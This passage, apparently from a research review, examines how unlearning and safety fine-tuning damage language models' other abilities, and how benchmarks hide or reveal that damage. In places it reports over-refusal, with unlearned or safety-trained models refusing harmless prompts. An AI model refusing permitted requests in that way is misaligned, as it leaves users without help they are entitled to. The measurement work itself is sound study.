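With all four methods, performance generally fell sooner and further on rarer conditions. Their average precision tended to drop by a fifth at levels of pruning that did less harm to performance on common conditions. The study calls this long-tail forgetting, following Holste and colleagues (2023). There were exceptions, and the scores for the rarest conditions are less certain because they also have few test images, as few as 55 for one condition.

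The overall score in this study was an unweighted mean across conditions, so a rare disease counted as much as a common one. The mean still hid the differences, because each of the 20 X-ray classes counted for only 5% of it. If average precision for one disease falls by 0.20, the mean falls by 0.01.

Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns several overlapping ways to recognise a disease that is common in its training data, and relies on fewer weights for a rare one. They did not test this explanation directly, and it may not apply to language models. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) compared how much knowledge compressed language models retained about popular and obscure subjects. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy usually fell by a larger fraction for popular subjects than for obscure ones, although some compression settings had the opposite effect.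 Overall accuracy hid these differences too. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the rarest knowledge suffers most, especially after unlearning, which targets a particular topic.

### What scores by subject can and cannot find

The obvious remedy is to report every subject separately, which would reveal a loss like the one in virology. This takes almost no extra work, because an evaluator who has run MMLU already has the model's answer to every question, and toolkits such as EvalScope can group the results by subject.

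Reporting a few chosen subjects is less reliable. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) uses college biology and computer security to test whether a model kept knowledge close to what it had to forget. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* reports college biology and college medicine scores beside the MMLU total in its biosecurity results. College biology is a sensible choice, but Li and colleagues found that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by 4.9 points in that subject and by 26.5 in virology. An evaluator who relied on college biology alone would have missed most of the damage in the biological subjects they reported.

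A subject score is also an average, so the same arithmetic applies within it. Suppose ten of the 166 virology questions were about vaccines, and a model went from answering them all correctly to guessing. Its virology score would fall by 4.5 points and its MMLU total by 0.05. With so few virology questions, a 4.5-point drop could easily be due to chance.

The questions may be faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. They found errors in 57% of the virology sample, and the official answer was wrong for about a third of the sample. If the sample is representative, only about 70 of the 166 virology questions are free of errors.

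Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 60% on the whole virology sample but 91% on the questions without these errors. Zephyr-7B's original 52.4% was therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks. A model can also lose points by learning the right answer to a question whose official answer is wrong, so Gema and colleagues' corrected questions would better test whether a model kept its knowledge of virology.

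Even a complete and accurate list of subject scores covers only the subjects in the suite. MMLU, for example, has no separate subject for pharmacology, immunology or bacteriology. A topic with no questions has a share of zero in the formula, so a model could lose it entirely without changing the total or any subject score. Unlearning with RMU has left knowledge holes, which are harmless questions that the original model answered well and the unlearned model answers badly. *RippleBench* (2025) looks for losses outside a fixed list of subjects by generating questions at increasing distances from the removed topic.

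Adding benchmarks can cover some of the missing topics, but only if the evaluator keeps the scores separate. If someone doubled MMLU by adding questions on other subjects and still reported one total, virology's share would halve, and the virology collapse that lowered Zephyr-7B's score by 0.31 points would lower it by 0.16.

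## How far does the damage from unlearning spread?

To find losses outside any fixed list of subjects, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for individual harmless questions that a model could no longer answer after unlearning. They call such a question a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
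3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

The fourth condition separates accidental losses from intended ones. If a medical student asks how a virus enters a cell and gets nonsense, that is a knowledge hole unless one of the forget-set texts explains the process.

### Two ways to find knowledge holes

Ko and colleagues first tested adjacent knowledge. They had a language model pick keywords from each forget-set text and write a harmless question about each keyword. For example, it could take "potassium nitrate" from instructions for a pipe bomb and ask how farmers use it. This step did not involve the unlearned model, so the questions were not biased towards its weaknesses.

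Ko and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train another language model, Llama-2-7B, to write questions that made the unlearned model fail. A judge model gave the full reward of 10 when the unlearned model answered a valid question with gibberish, less when the answer was better, and nothing when the question was invalid. Llama-2-7B also received bonuses for varying its questions. Ko and colleagues kept only the questions that the judge gave a 10.

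Finally, they used GPT-4o mini to remove questions that were invalid or that a forget-set text could help answer. They also removed near-duplicates from the search results. For RMU, this cut the adjacent questions from 1,000 to 105 and the searched-for questions from 1,627 to 75. The RMU forget set consists of biology papers with a lot of harmless content, so the filter probably discarded many questions a student might reasonably ask.

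The RMU model was the public version of Zephyr-7B from the WMDP experiments. Ko and colleagues used three other methods to train Mistral-7B to forget 50 harmful replies on subjects such as drugs and weapons. LLMU and GAKL both use gradient ascent to make the model less likely to produce the forget-set text. LLMU also trains the model to give irrelevant replies to harmful prompts, while GAKL penalises changes to the model's output on the retain set. NPOGD treats the harmful replies as examples to avoid and adds ordinary training on the retain set.

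A judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete reply. The table gives average scores before and after unlearning, and the share of answers that scored 1 afterwards.

| Method | Adjacent questions | Scoring 1 | Searched-for questions | Scoring 1 | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.85 → 4.50 | 45.7% | 7.75 → 1.04 | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 |
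| LLMU | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5% | 5.88 → 1.13 | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| GAKL | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2% | 6.10 → 1.13 | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7% | 6.22 → 1.19 | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 |

The original models scored 1 on at most 1% of these questions. MMLU scores showed almost none of the damage, and rose slightly for NPOGD. MT-Bench showed more of it, with clear drops for LLMU and GAKL, but missed most of the damage from RMU. TruthfulQA scores rose for the three Mistral models, probably because that benchmark had served as their retain set.

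In many of the failures, the model doesn't write a sensible answer. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here". The LLMU model answered a question about losing weight with a remark about the smell of freedom and sugarcane in Cuba. MMLU can miss these failures because its answers are single letters.

### What the 98.7% measures

The 98.7% failure rate for RMU is 74 of 75 questions. It shows that the failures recur on a second attempt, but it does not estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use, because Ko and colleagues selected all 75 questions from those the model had already failed.

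The 45.7% for adjacent questions is closer to a failure rate, but only for questions about keywords from the forget set. Because it is based on 105 questions, its margin of error is about ten percentage points.

Some of the questions found by the search may not be knowledge holes, because the filter checked the first and fourth conditions but not whether the original model had answered well. For the three Mistral models, the original model averaged only about 6 on these questions, one of which asked the model what makes it feel most alive.

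For RMU, the search mainly found topics in virology, vaccines and related research, so it found more damage close to the target. For the other three methods, the topics included food, folklore and entertainment, which are much further from drugs and weapons.

GPT-4o mini supplied the reward during the search and graded the final answers, so any quirk in its scoring could have affected both. To check, Ko and colleagues repeated the LLMU experiment three times, this time updating all of the model's weights, and graded the answers with three OpenAI models. The choice of judge mattered little, as the share of adjacent answers scoring 1 was 24.2%, 22.4% or 21.5%, depending on the judge. Results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of about two points around an average score of 5.2 under GPT-4o mini. A single unlearned model's result could therefore be far from typical for its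 method.

A more serious gap is the lack of a control, in which a model is fine-tuned just as much on harmless text and then searched in the same way. Any fine-tuning changes some answers, and a search that rewards failures will probably find some in any model. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, after 400 steps of LLMU training, the model still gave harmful replies to 54% of the forget-set prompts, and its adjacent score was 7.16, down only slightly from 7.26. But the search had already found questions on which it averaged only 1.71. Without the control, we can't tell how much of that low score is specific to unlearning. The adjacent results are more reliable, because ordinary fine-tuning would be unlikely to ruin nearly half of a model's answers.

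In the same training run, nearly all of the adjacent damage occurred while training was removing the last two harmful replies. At step 600, the model gave harmful replies to two of the 50 prompts (4%), and its adjacent score was still 7.01. By step 740 it gave none, but the adjacent score had fallen to 3.45 and MT-Bench had dropped from 6.32 to 5.08. This was one run, but it suggests that requiring zero harmful replies can account for much of the damage.

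### Damage triggered by words and phrasing

After unlearning, a model can fail harmless questions because they share wording with the forget set. In *Position*, a paper on the weaknesses of unlearning benchmarks, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the WMDP forget texts. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct.

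The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU model's accuracy across MMLU fell by about 28 percentage points, to near chance. One term from the forget texts was apparently enough to trigger the meaningless activations that RMU produces. The model could therefore fail an economics question because it mentions the virus, even though its knowledge of economics is intact.

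Thaker and colleagues also combined questions from TOFU so that one prompt asked about both an author the model should forget and one it should remember. They tested a model trained to say it does not know, and ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set. Both did well when asked about the remembered author alone, but often refused the entire paired prompt. Gradient ascent's results varied less between separate and paired questions, although it scored lower on the separate ones.

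Most evaluations would miss such failures. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024, and 82% of them tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions, although real users have no reason to separate the two.

Models that take images as well as text have similar problems. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained such models to forget unsafe answers about images. They then reused innocuous patterns from those answers, such as a numbered list of steps or "fill A with B", in 800 prompts about cooking, home repair and other harmless topics.

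RMU lowered the average quality of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to these prompts from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. Scores on two standard image benchmarks, MM-Vet and POPE, either improved or hardly changed. The score on a third, VizWiz, fell from 39.6 to 31.7, so the standard benchmarks did show some of the damage. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unsafe questions refused 32.5% of the harmless prompts. Some of the prompts are odd, such as a request for a cake recipe that must use the phrase "Ignite ... from", so the results are better read as a stress test than as an estimate of how often the models fail in everyday use.

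### Damage at increasing distances

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how damage changes with distance from the target. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately, using three algorithms on each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. After each run, they tested the model on the forgotten passages, on other passages from the same topic, and on passages from the other topics.

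The main measure was perplexity after unlearning divided by perplexity before. With gradient ascent on Llama, the average ratio was 5.20 for the forgotten passages, 3.80 for other passages on the same topic and 2.42 for other topics. The order was the same for every combination of model and algorithm, but the amount of damage varied widely. With the other two algorithms, NPO and UNDIAL, perplexity on the forgotten passages rose by a factor of at most 1.65. Gradient ascent has no retain loss, so its results show what can happen when nothing in training protects the rest of the model.

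A model may still be able to answer questions when its perplexity rises, so Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages. They tested only Llama with gradient ascent.

| Questions about | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten passages | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
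| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

The loss on unrelated topics was almost a third of the loss on the target. Losses on the same topic and on other topics differed by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. In this experiment, most of the drop in damage came immediately outside the forget set, and a small loss seems to extend across the rest of the model's knowledge.

*RippleBench* measures the spread in more detail, using 352,961 multiple-choice questions on Wikipedia topics at increasing distances from 584 topics in the WMDP biology questions. All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama-3-8B did the most damage near the target. Accuracy recovered smoothly with distance under ELM, while TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. For ELM and RMU, each method's pattern of damage looked almost the same on other base models, so a developer may be able to use a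 method's results on one model to predict roughly how its damage will spread on another.

In *RippleBench*, accuracy fell much less on questions about topics close to the target than on the WMDP questions. This damage looks milder than what Ko and colleagues found, which was that RMU spoiled almost half of the answers to adjacent questions. The format probably explains part of the difference, since Ko and colleagues required written answers and *RippleBench* used multiple choice.

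In an earlier study, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) found losses in related subjects after a model had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They gave the model, Eldan and Russinovich's version of Llama-2-7B, about 50 text openings in each of five areas: English mythology, Dungeons and Dragons, the production of the Harry Potter films, *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Wizard of Oz*. GPT-4 judged how much familiarity with each area the model's continuations showed, and familiarity fell in four of the five.

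That result is suggestive, but the measure gives higher scores for distinctive names, which the unlearning had trained the model to avoid. Lynch and colleagues also found that the model answered Harry Potter trivia about as well as the original model did. Its lower familiarity score on English mythology may therefore reflect a change in how it writes rather than a loss of knowledge.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, offer a mathematical account of why damage concentrates near the target. They compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forgotten data. This excludes losses that deleting the data would cause anyway. For linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, they consider removing one data point, x_f, by gradient ascent. The expected extra squared error on a retained point, x_q, is then approximately:

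extra error = c × σ² × ⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

Here, σ² is the amount of noise in the data, and c depends on the forgotten point and the length of training. The inner product ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ measures how much the two points' features overlap. Doubling the overlap quadruples the extra error, and a point with no overlap has almost no extra error.

Language models are far more complicated, but they show the same general pattern. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) and *GONE* (2026) both report that unlearning does more damage to retained knowledge when the model represents it more like the forgotten material. These representations need not match a person's idea of which subjects are related. This may be why an incidental virus name in a question about something else can spoil the model's answer.

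### Attempts to repair the holes

An obvious remedy is to train the model on the questions it now fails. Ko and colleagues tried this on the LLMU model, first with ordinary fine-tuning and separately by training it to match the original model's outputs, and then ran a new search. In the table, the percentages in brackets are the shares of answers scoring 1.

| Repair | Harmful replies | Adjacent questions | Known searched-for questions | Newly found questions |
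|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.45 (38.5%) | — | 1.13 (89.4%) |
| Fine-tuning | 10% | 7.49 (0%) | 5.00 (10.6%) | 1.46 (65.5%) |
| Matching the original | 90% | 7.23 (0%) | 5.85 (0%) | 2.25 (15.0%) |

Both repairs restored the adjacent answers but also brought back some harmful ones. Matching the original model restored the adjacent answers better, but it brought back nearly all of the harmful behaviour. The repair questions were harmless, so the model can't have learned the harmful replies from them. LLMU had evidently suppressed the knowledge behind those replies without removing it.

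Ko and colleagues also added known holes to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. Harmful replies stayed at zero this time, but the repair was incomplete even on questions in the retain set. Of 600 questions found by search and added in the first round, 62.0% still scored below 2, down from 89.7%. A new search after each of three rounds found questions on which 87% to 95% of answers scored 1. The average score on adjacent questions went from 3.45 to 6.15, then 2.45, then 4.66. These swings may partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

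Dolgova and Stich's analysis suggests why a repair may not carry over to new questions. They consider a method that gives the forgotten examples random labels while fine-tuning on the retained data. In their simplified model, fine-tuning on all the retained data can restore the right predictions for that data, but predictions for new examples that overlap with the forgotten data can still be wrong. They recommend replacing the random labels with predictions from a small model trained on similar retained examples. This brought an image classifier much closer to one retrained without the forgotten data, but they did not test it on language models.

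Some damage may be unavoidable. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves exactly when no single training step can achieve a set amount of forgetting without increasing the loss on the retain set, given a fixed limit on how much the step can change the weights. In the extreme case, the forget set and the retain set are identical, so any forgetting also damages what the developer wants to keep.

For vision-language models, You and colleagues propose a repair called SPAR, which is meant to identify general patterns of language in the model's activations and exclude them from the forget loss. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, answer quality on the harmless prompts was 7.07, close to the original 7.17, and the model gave no harmful replies in the safety test. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answer quality was also almost fully restored, but the rate of harmful replies rose from 17% before unlearning to 80%. You and colleagues suggest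 that SPAR wrongly classified the model's refusals as a general pattern to protect, and that harmful content was harder to separate from ordinary language in the smaller model's internal representation.

### Predicting damage before unlearning

After their repairs failed, Ko and colleagues recommended predicting which knowledge is at risk before unlearning begins. Su and colleagues attempted this by estimating a damage ratio for each pair of forget set and test set:

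ρ = log(perplexity ratio on the test set) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

If perplexity quadruples on the forgotten passages and doubles on the test passages, ρ is 0.5. A value of 0 means no damage to the test passages, and 1 means as much damage to them as to the forgotten passages.

They trained three standard statistical models to predict ρ from 80 features of the texts, such as their length, their vocabulary and how similar the two sets are in meaning. The most predictive feature was the distance between the sets' average embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The closer the two sets were, the more damage the statistical models predicted. The statistical models did not use the unlearned model or any measurement from it.

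Su and colleagues fitted the predictors on nine topics and kept the tenth for a final test. Within the nine, they also left out one topic at a time to test each predictor on an unfamiliar subject. A developer would naturally choose the predictor that did best in this first check. On the tenth topic, that predictor would have explained 50% to 57% of the variation in damage for gradient ascent and NPO, and 82% to 87% for UNDIAL. Su and colleagues highlight the best predictor in each test separately, which makes the results look better. For gradient ascent on Qwen, for example, they highlight one that explained 75% on the tenth topic, but a developer using the first check would have chosen one that explained only 50%.

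It is less clear how well the predictors rank test sets from most to least at risk. Su and colleagues report rank correlations as high as 0.93 (1 is a perfect ranking) when they left out one topic at a time. But in a separate experiment on Llama with the same procedure, the correlations for the full set of features were only 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the algorithm. These figures are hard to reconcile, especially for UNDIAL, where the correlations were 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in the main results but 0.59 in the separate experiment.

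The predictors also have to be trained on completed unlearning runs, in this case 90 for each combination of model and algorithm. Doing that many runs makes sense for a developer who expects many removal requests, but not for one who plans to unlearn a single subject. The predictors estimate changes in perplexity, and Su and colleagues did not test them on RMU or on whether a model still writes usable answers. For now, such predictions could help a developer decide which subjects to test first, but they can't replace testing after unlearning.

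## Does the measured cost of safety training depend on how hard the test is?

Unlearning usually does the most damage near the removed subject, so an evaluator knows where to look first. Safety fine-tuning offers no such starting point, because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and no exam subject is closely related to refusal. Much of the search for the resulting loss of ability has focused on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers call this loss the safety tax.

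In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the tax formally. Let J(θ) be the expected score of a model with weights θ on harmless reasoning problems drawn from some source D, such as mathematics or coding tasks. If θ₀ stands for the weights before safety training and θ for the weights after it, then:

tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

The tax depends on D, so the same training can have no tax on one set of problems and a large one on another. The formula also counts any gain as zero, so on a noisy test, a model that lost nothing would appear to have a tax about half the time.

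*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term to any loss of general performance, including in conversation, and defines the loss as inevitable. Some of the results below show no loss, so it is better to leave inevitability out of the definition.

### Losses on easy and hard tests

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 safety examples, updating all the weights. They compared DirectRefusal, a dataset that pairs each harmful request with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, with SafeChain, which contains long chains of thought. They tested the main model, s1.1-32B, on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that strong reasoning models mostly solve.

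Ten minutes of refusal training with DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on the three tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. All three scores ended below those of the ordinary chat model from which s1.1-32B was developed, so the model lost more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered average accuracy only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

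Three later papers let us compare results by benchmark. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) fine-tuned two smaller models on SafeChain and two other safety-reasoning datasets, STAR-1 and R2D-R1. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the DirectRefusal experiment and added GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared SafeChain with its own method, CRAFT, on two more models. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after safety training, with the easier mathematics tests on the left.

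| Study and model | Safety data | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | — | 91.6 → 48.8 | 58.6 → 35.4 | 40.0 → 13.3 | — |
| Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B | SafeChain | — | 91.6 → 87.4 | 58.6 → 51.5 | 40.0 → 30.0 | — |
| Jia and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R2D-R1 | — | 92.0 → 86.8 | 49.2 → 46.5 | 46.3 → 39.6 | 30.5 → 29.4 |
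| Jia and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SafeChain | — | 92.0 → 91.1 | 49.2 → 48.5 | 46.3 → 42.6 | 30.5 → 28.6 |
| Jia and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1 | — | 92.0 → 91.8 | 49.2 → 47.5 | 46.3 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 31.9 |
| Jia and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | R2D-R1 | — | 96.4 → 91.7 | 59.5 → 51.8 | 74.2 → 60.1 | 40.6 → 36.0 |
| Jia and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | SafeChain | — | 96.4 → 95.0 | 59.5 → 57.0 | 74.2 → 67.6 | 40.6 → 39.1 |
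| Jia and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | STAR-1 | — | 96.4 → 95.5 | 59.5 → 59.8 | 74.2 → 74.7 | 40.6 → 42.6 |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 94.1 → 58.1 | 92.6 → 74.4 | 60.1 → 35.4 | 26.7 → 20.0 | — |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 81.0 → 26.6 | 81.4 → 10.2 | 39.9 → 25.8 | — | — |
| Luo and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SafeChain | — | 91.8 → 87.0 | — | 50.7 → 45.3 | — |
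| Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | SafeChain | — | 95.2 → 85.0 | — | 70.0 → 62.5 | — |

AIME24 lost more points than MATH-500 in six of the nine rows where both scores fell, which gives some support to the idea that hard tests reveal more damage. Two of the three exceptions used DirectRefusal, which did the most harm overall. When damage is that severe, an easy test can lose more points simply because its score starts higher. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, MATH-500 fell by 43 points and AIME24 by 27, but AIME24 started at only 40. As a share of the starting score, AIME24 lost two thirds and MATH-500 a little under half.

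STAR-1 lowered no score by more than 1.7 points for either of Jia and colleagues' models. They describe the losses from R2D-R1 and SafeChain as particularly noticeable on AIME24 and AIME25. R2D-R1 did lower Qwen3-8B's AIME24 score by 14.2 points, but its AIME25 score fell by only 4.5 points, slightly less than its MATH-500 score, even though both models found AIME25 harder than AIME24. If difficulty alone determined the loss, the AIME25 score should have fallen the most.

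These figures might have been worse with longer training. Jia and colleagues trained on R2D-R1 and SafeChain for one pass instead of five because they had seen longer training substantially reduce reasoning performance. In their tests, SafeChain reduced performance without improving either model's safety scores.

### Why difficulty should matter, up to a point

An easy test can miss damage because of a ceiling effect, in which the original model has more ability than the test requires. On a multiple-choice question, the probability that a model gives to the correct letter might fall from 95% to 60% without changing the score, because that letter would still be the most likely one.

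When a test is already nearly impossible for a model, the score has little room to fall, which is called a floor effect. Guessing on GPQA scores about 25%. Xie and colleagues' smaller model scored 25.8% after DirectRefusal, so GPQA could hardly have shown any further damage.

Between the floor and the ceiling, long reasoning can turn a small drop in accuracy per step into a much larger drop in the score. Suppose a problem takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability r, and any mistake spoils the answer. If mistakes are independent, the model solves the problem with probability rⁿ. The hypothetical numbers below show what happens if safety training lowers r from 99% to 98%.

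| Steps | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1 | 90.4 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 60.5 | 36.4 | 24.1 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The same small decline in reliability lowers the score by five times as many points on a 50-step task as on a five-step task, but by almost nothing on a 500-step task, because the original model already fails nearly every time. In this mathematical model, a slight fall in reliability lowers the score most when the starting score is about 37%. Real reasoning models catch some of their own mistakes, so the exact figure means little, but a test of medium difficulty for the original model is a sensible choice.

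Quantization saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. This introduces small errors throughout the model, much as the illustration assumes, so research on quantization offers a rough check. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that one form of quantization lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 4.17 points on a set of 120 AIME problems, by 1.40 on MATH-500 and not at all on GSM8K. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) also found that losses were smallest on school arithmetic, larger on mixed competition problems and largest on AIME. These results support the mechanism, but safety training may damage models differently.

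### When the easiest test falls furthest

Xie and colleagues' results for s1.1-32B show the opposite pattern, with the largest loss on the easiest test. The model's score fell 36 points on GSM8K, 18 on MATH-500 and 7 on AIME24. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, so a small fall in reliability at each step can't easily explain such a large loss. More likely, DirectRefusal changed how the model responds to any question. If the model had learned to think only briefly, or to refuse, it would fail easy problems as well as hard ones.

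The evaluation probably also hid some of the loss on AIME24. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) for the thinking and the answer together. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), two other reasoning models averaged 17,000 to 19,000 tokens on AIME problems. Under that limit, s1.1-32B may have run out of space on many problems even before safety training, and such problems cannot show a loss. Its starting score was 26.7%, compared with 40.0% in Huang and colleagues' test. The limit in effect made the test harder and left less room for the score to fall.

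Xie and colleagues attribute the tax to mismatched training data. Most safety examples come from another model or from people, so fine-tuning on them pulls the model away from its own way of writing. To fix this, they have the model rewrite each thought and answer in its own words before training on them. They discard rewrites that run too long or comment on the task, and use the original text instead.

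Rewriting the training examples raised s1.1-7B's average reasoning accuracy after DirectRefusal safety training from 18.5% to 48.7%, compared with 57.8% before any safety training. Its average safety score fell slightly, from 99.5% to 96.3%. In a separate experiment with 600 training examples, reasoning accuracy was 29.0% when none were rewritten and 66.4% when all were.

This is good evidence that rewriting helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by reducing mismatch, because rewriting also replaces DirectRefusal's fixed thought with varied ones. The gain was only 3.4 points on STAR-1, which already contained more deliberate reasoning. Xie and colleagues show that accuracy falls as a model's answers to MATH-500 become less similar to the original model's. Part of that correlation would be expected whatever the cause, because a model that starts getting problems wrong will write different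 answers.

Training settings may matter as much as the data. Training on STAR-1 lowered the MATH-500 score by 27 points in Xie and colleagues' experiment on s1.1-7B, but by less than one point in both of Jia and colleagues' experiments. The models differ, but Xie and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times as high, so each update moved the weights further. A measured loss therefore describes a particular combination of model, data and training settings.

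### Methods that report no tax

Several methods reportedly make models safer with little or no loss of reasoning ability, and sometimes with a gain. However, mathematics practice in the training data can hide a loss caused by safety training.

Sun and colleagues train on safety examples together with mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems. At each step they compute two gradients, which are the directions of change that would most reduce the safety loss and the reasoning loss. Call them g_s and g_r. When the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

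corrected g_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

To a first approximation, the corrected safety update can't make the model worse at the reasoning problems used in training. Larger steps can still do harm, and the formula doesn't protect abilities that those problems don't use.

Sun and colleagues describe this as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". For their seven-billion-parameter model, the average over five tests fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, and AIME24 stayed at 56.7%. But LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. When they left out the general reasoning data, LiveCodeBench fell to 30.1% and MATH-500 ended at 90.6% instead of 93.1%, so training on that data had evidently prevented part of the loss.

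A fairer baseline would be a model that received the same reasoning practice without the safety training. Sun and colleagues use that comparison when they derive the tax of a single training step, but their main results compare the finished model with the original. For their largest model, with 671 billion parameters, the only general test they report is MMLU, which is a poor measure of long reasoning. The model's score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

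CRAFT uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to make both the chain of thought and the final answer safer. Luo and colleagues report that it improved average performance on three mathematics tests and LiveCodeBench by 8.0% in relative terms, with the averages rising by 4.4 points for one model and 3.3 for the other. They had added harmless prompts to the training because safety data alone reduced the models' abilities and caused over-refusal. They credit the gains to training that exposes the model to high-quality reasoning, so the result does not show that safety training by itself preserves ability.

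Other results are harder to explain by practice. Jia and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, using only the prompts from STAR-1. AIME24 scores rose by 3.2 points on one model and 0.9 on the other, and the largest loss on any of the four reasoning tests was 1.2 points. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used only DirectRefusal, the dataset that did so much damage in the experiments above. They trained a small add-on that restricts how the weights can change, rather than updating all the weights.

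Xue and Mirzasoleiman's three models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and kept reasoning scores close to the originals on AIME24, GPQA and two programming tests, though some scores dropped slightly, such as the eight-billion-parameter model's on AIME24. They suggest that refusing requires only a simple change to the weights, while full fine-tuning makes many unnecessary changes that interfere with reasoning. Since the training included no mathematics, this is the best evidence here that safety training can avoid reducing reasoning ability.

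A report that safety training left reasoning intact also needs evidence that the training made the model safer. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal examples with a similar add-on, average reasoning accuracy went from 57.8% to 58.0%, but the average safety score stayed at 38.3%. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, reduced unsafe output with just 30 training prompts and largely kept accuracy on a 200-question mathematics test. They present this as a case study of one three-billion-parameter model and leave open whether the result generalises.

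### What a 30-question contest can show

AIME24 has the right difficulty for many of these models, but it has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. The ten-point loss that Huang and colleagues measured with SafeChain equals three questions, and the loss in Xie and colleagues' larger model equals two.

Reasoning models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve different problems on different runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with especially severe variation on small tests such as AIME24. Changing the hardware alone moved one model's AIME24 score by up to 8 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores from 41.7% to 61.7% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME24,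 depending on the random seed. A model's score could therefore change by two or three questions without any safety training.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. Xue and Mirzasoleiman averaged eight attempts at each question, which is much better than one but still leaves some noise. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, the eight-attempt averages of two unchanged models on AIME24 differed by about four points between seeds, more than some of the gains and losses in the table.

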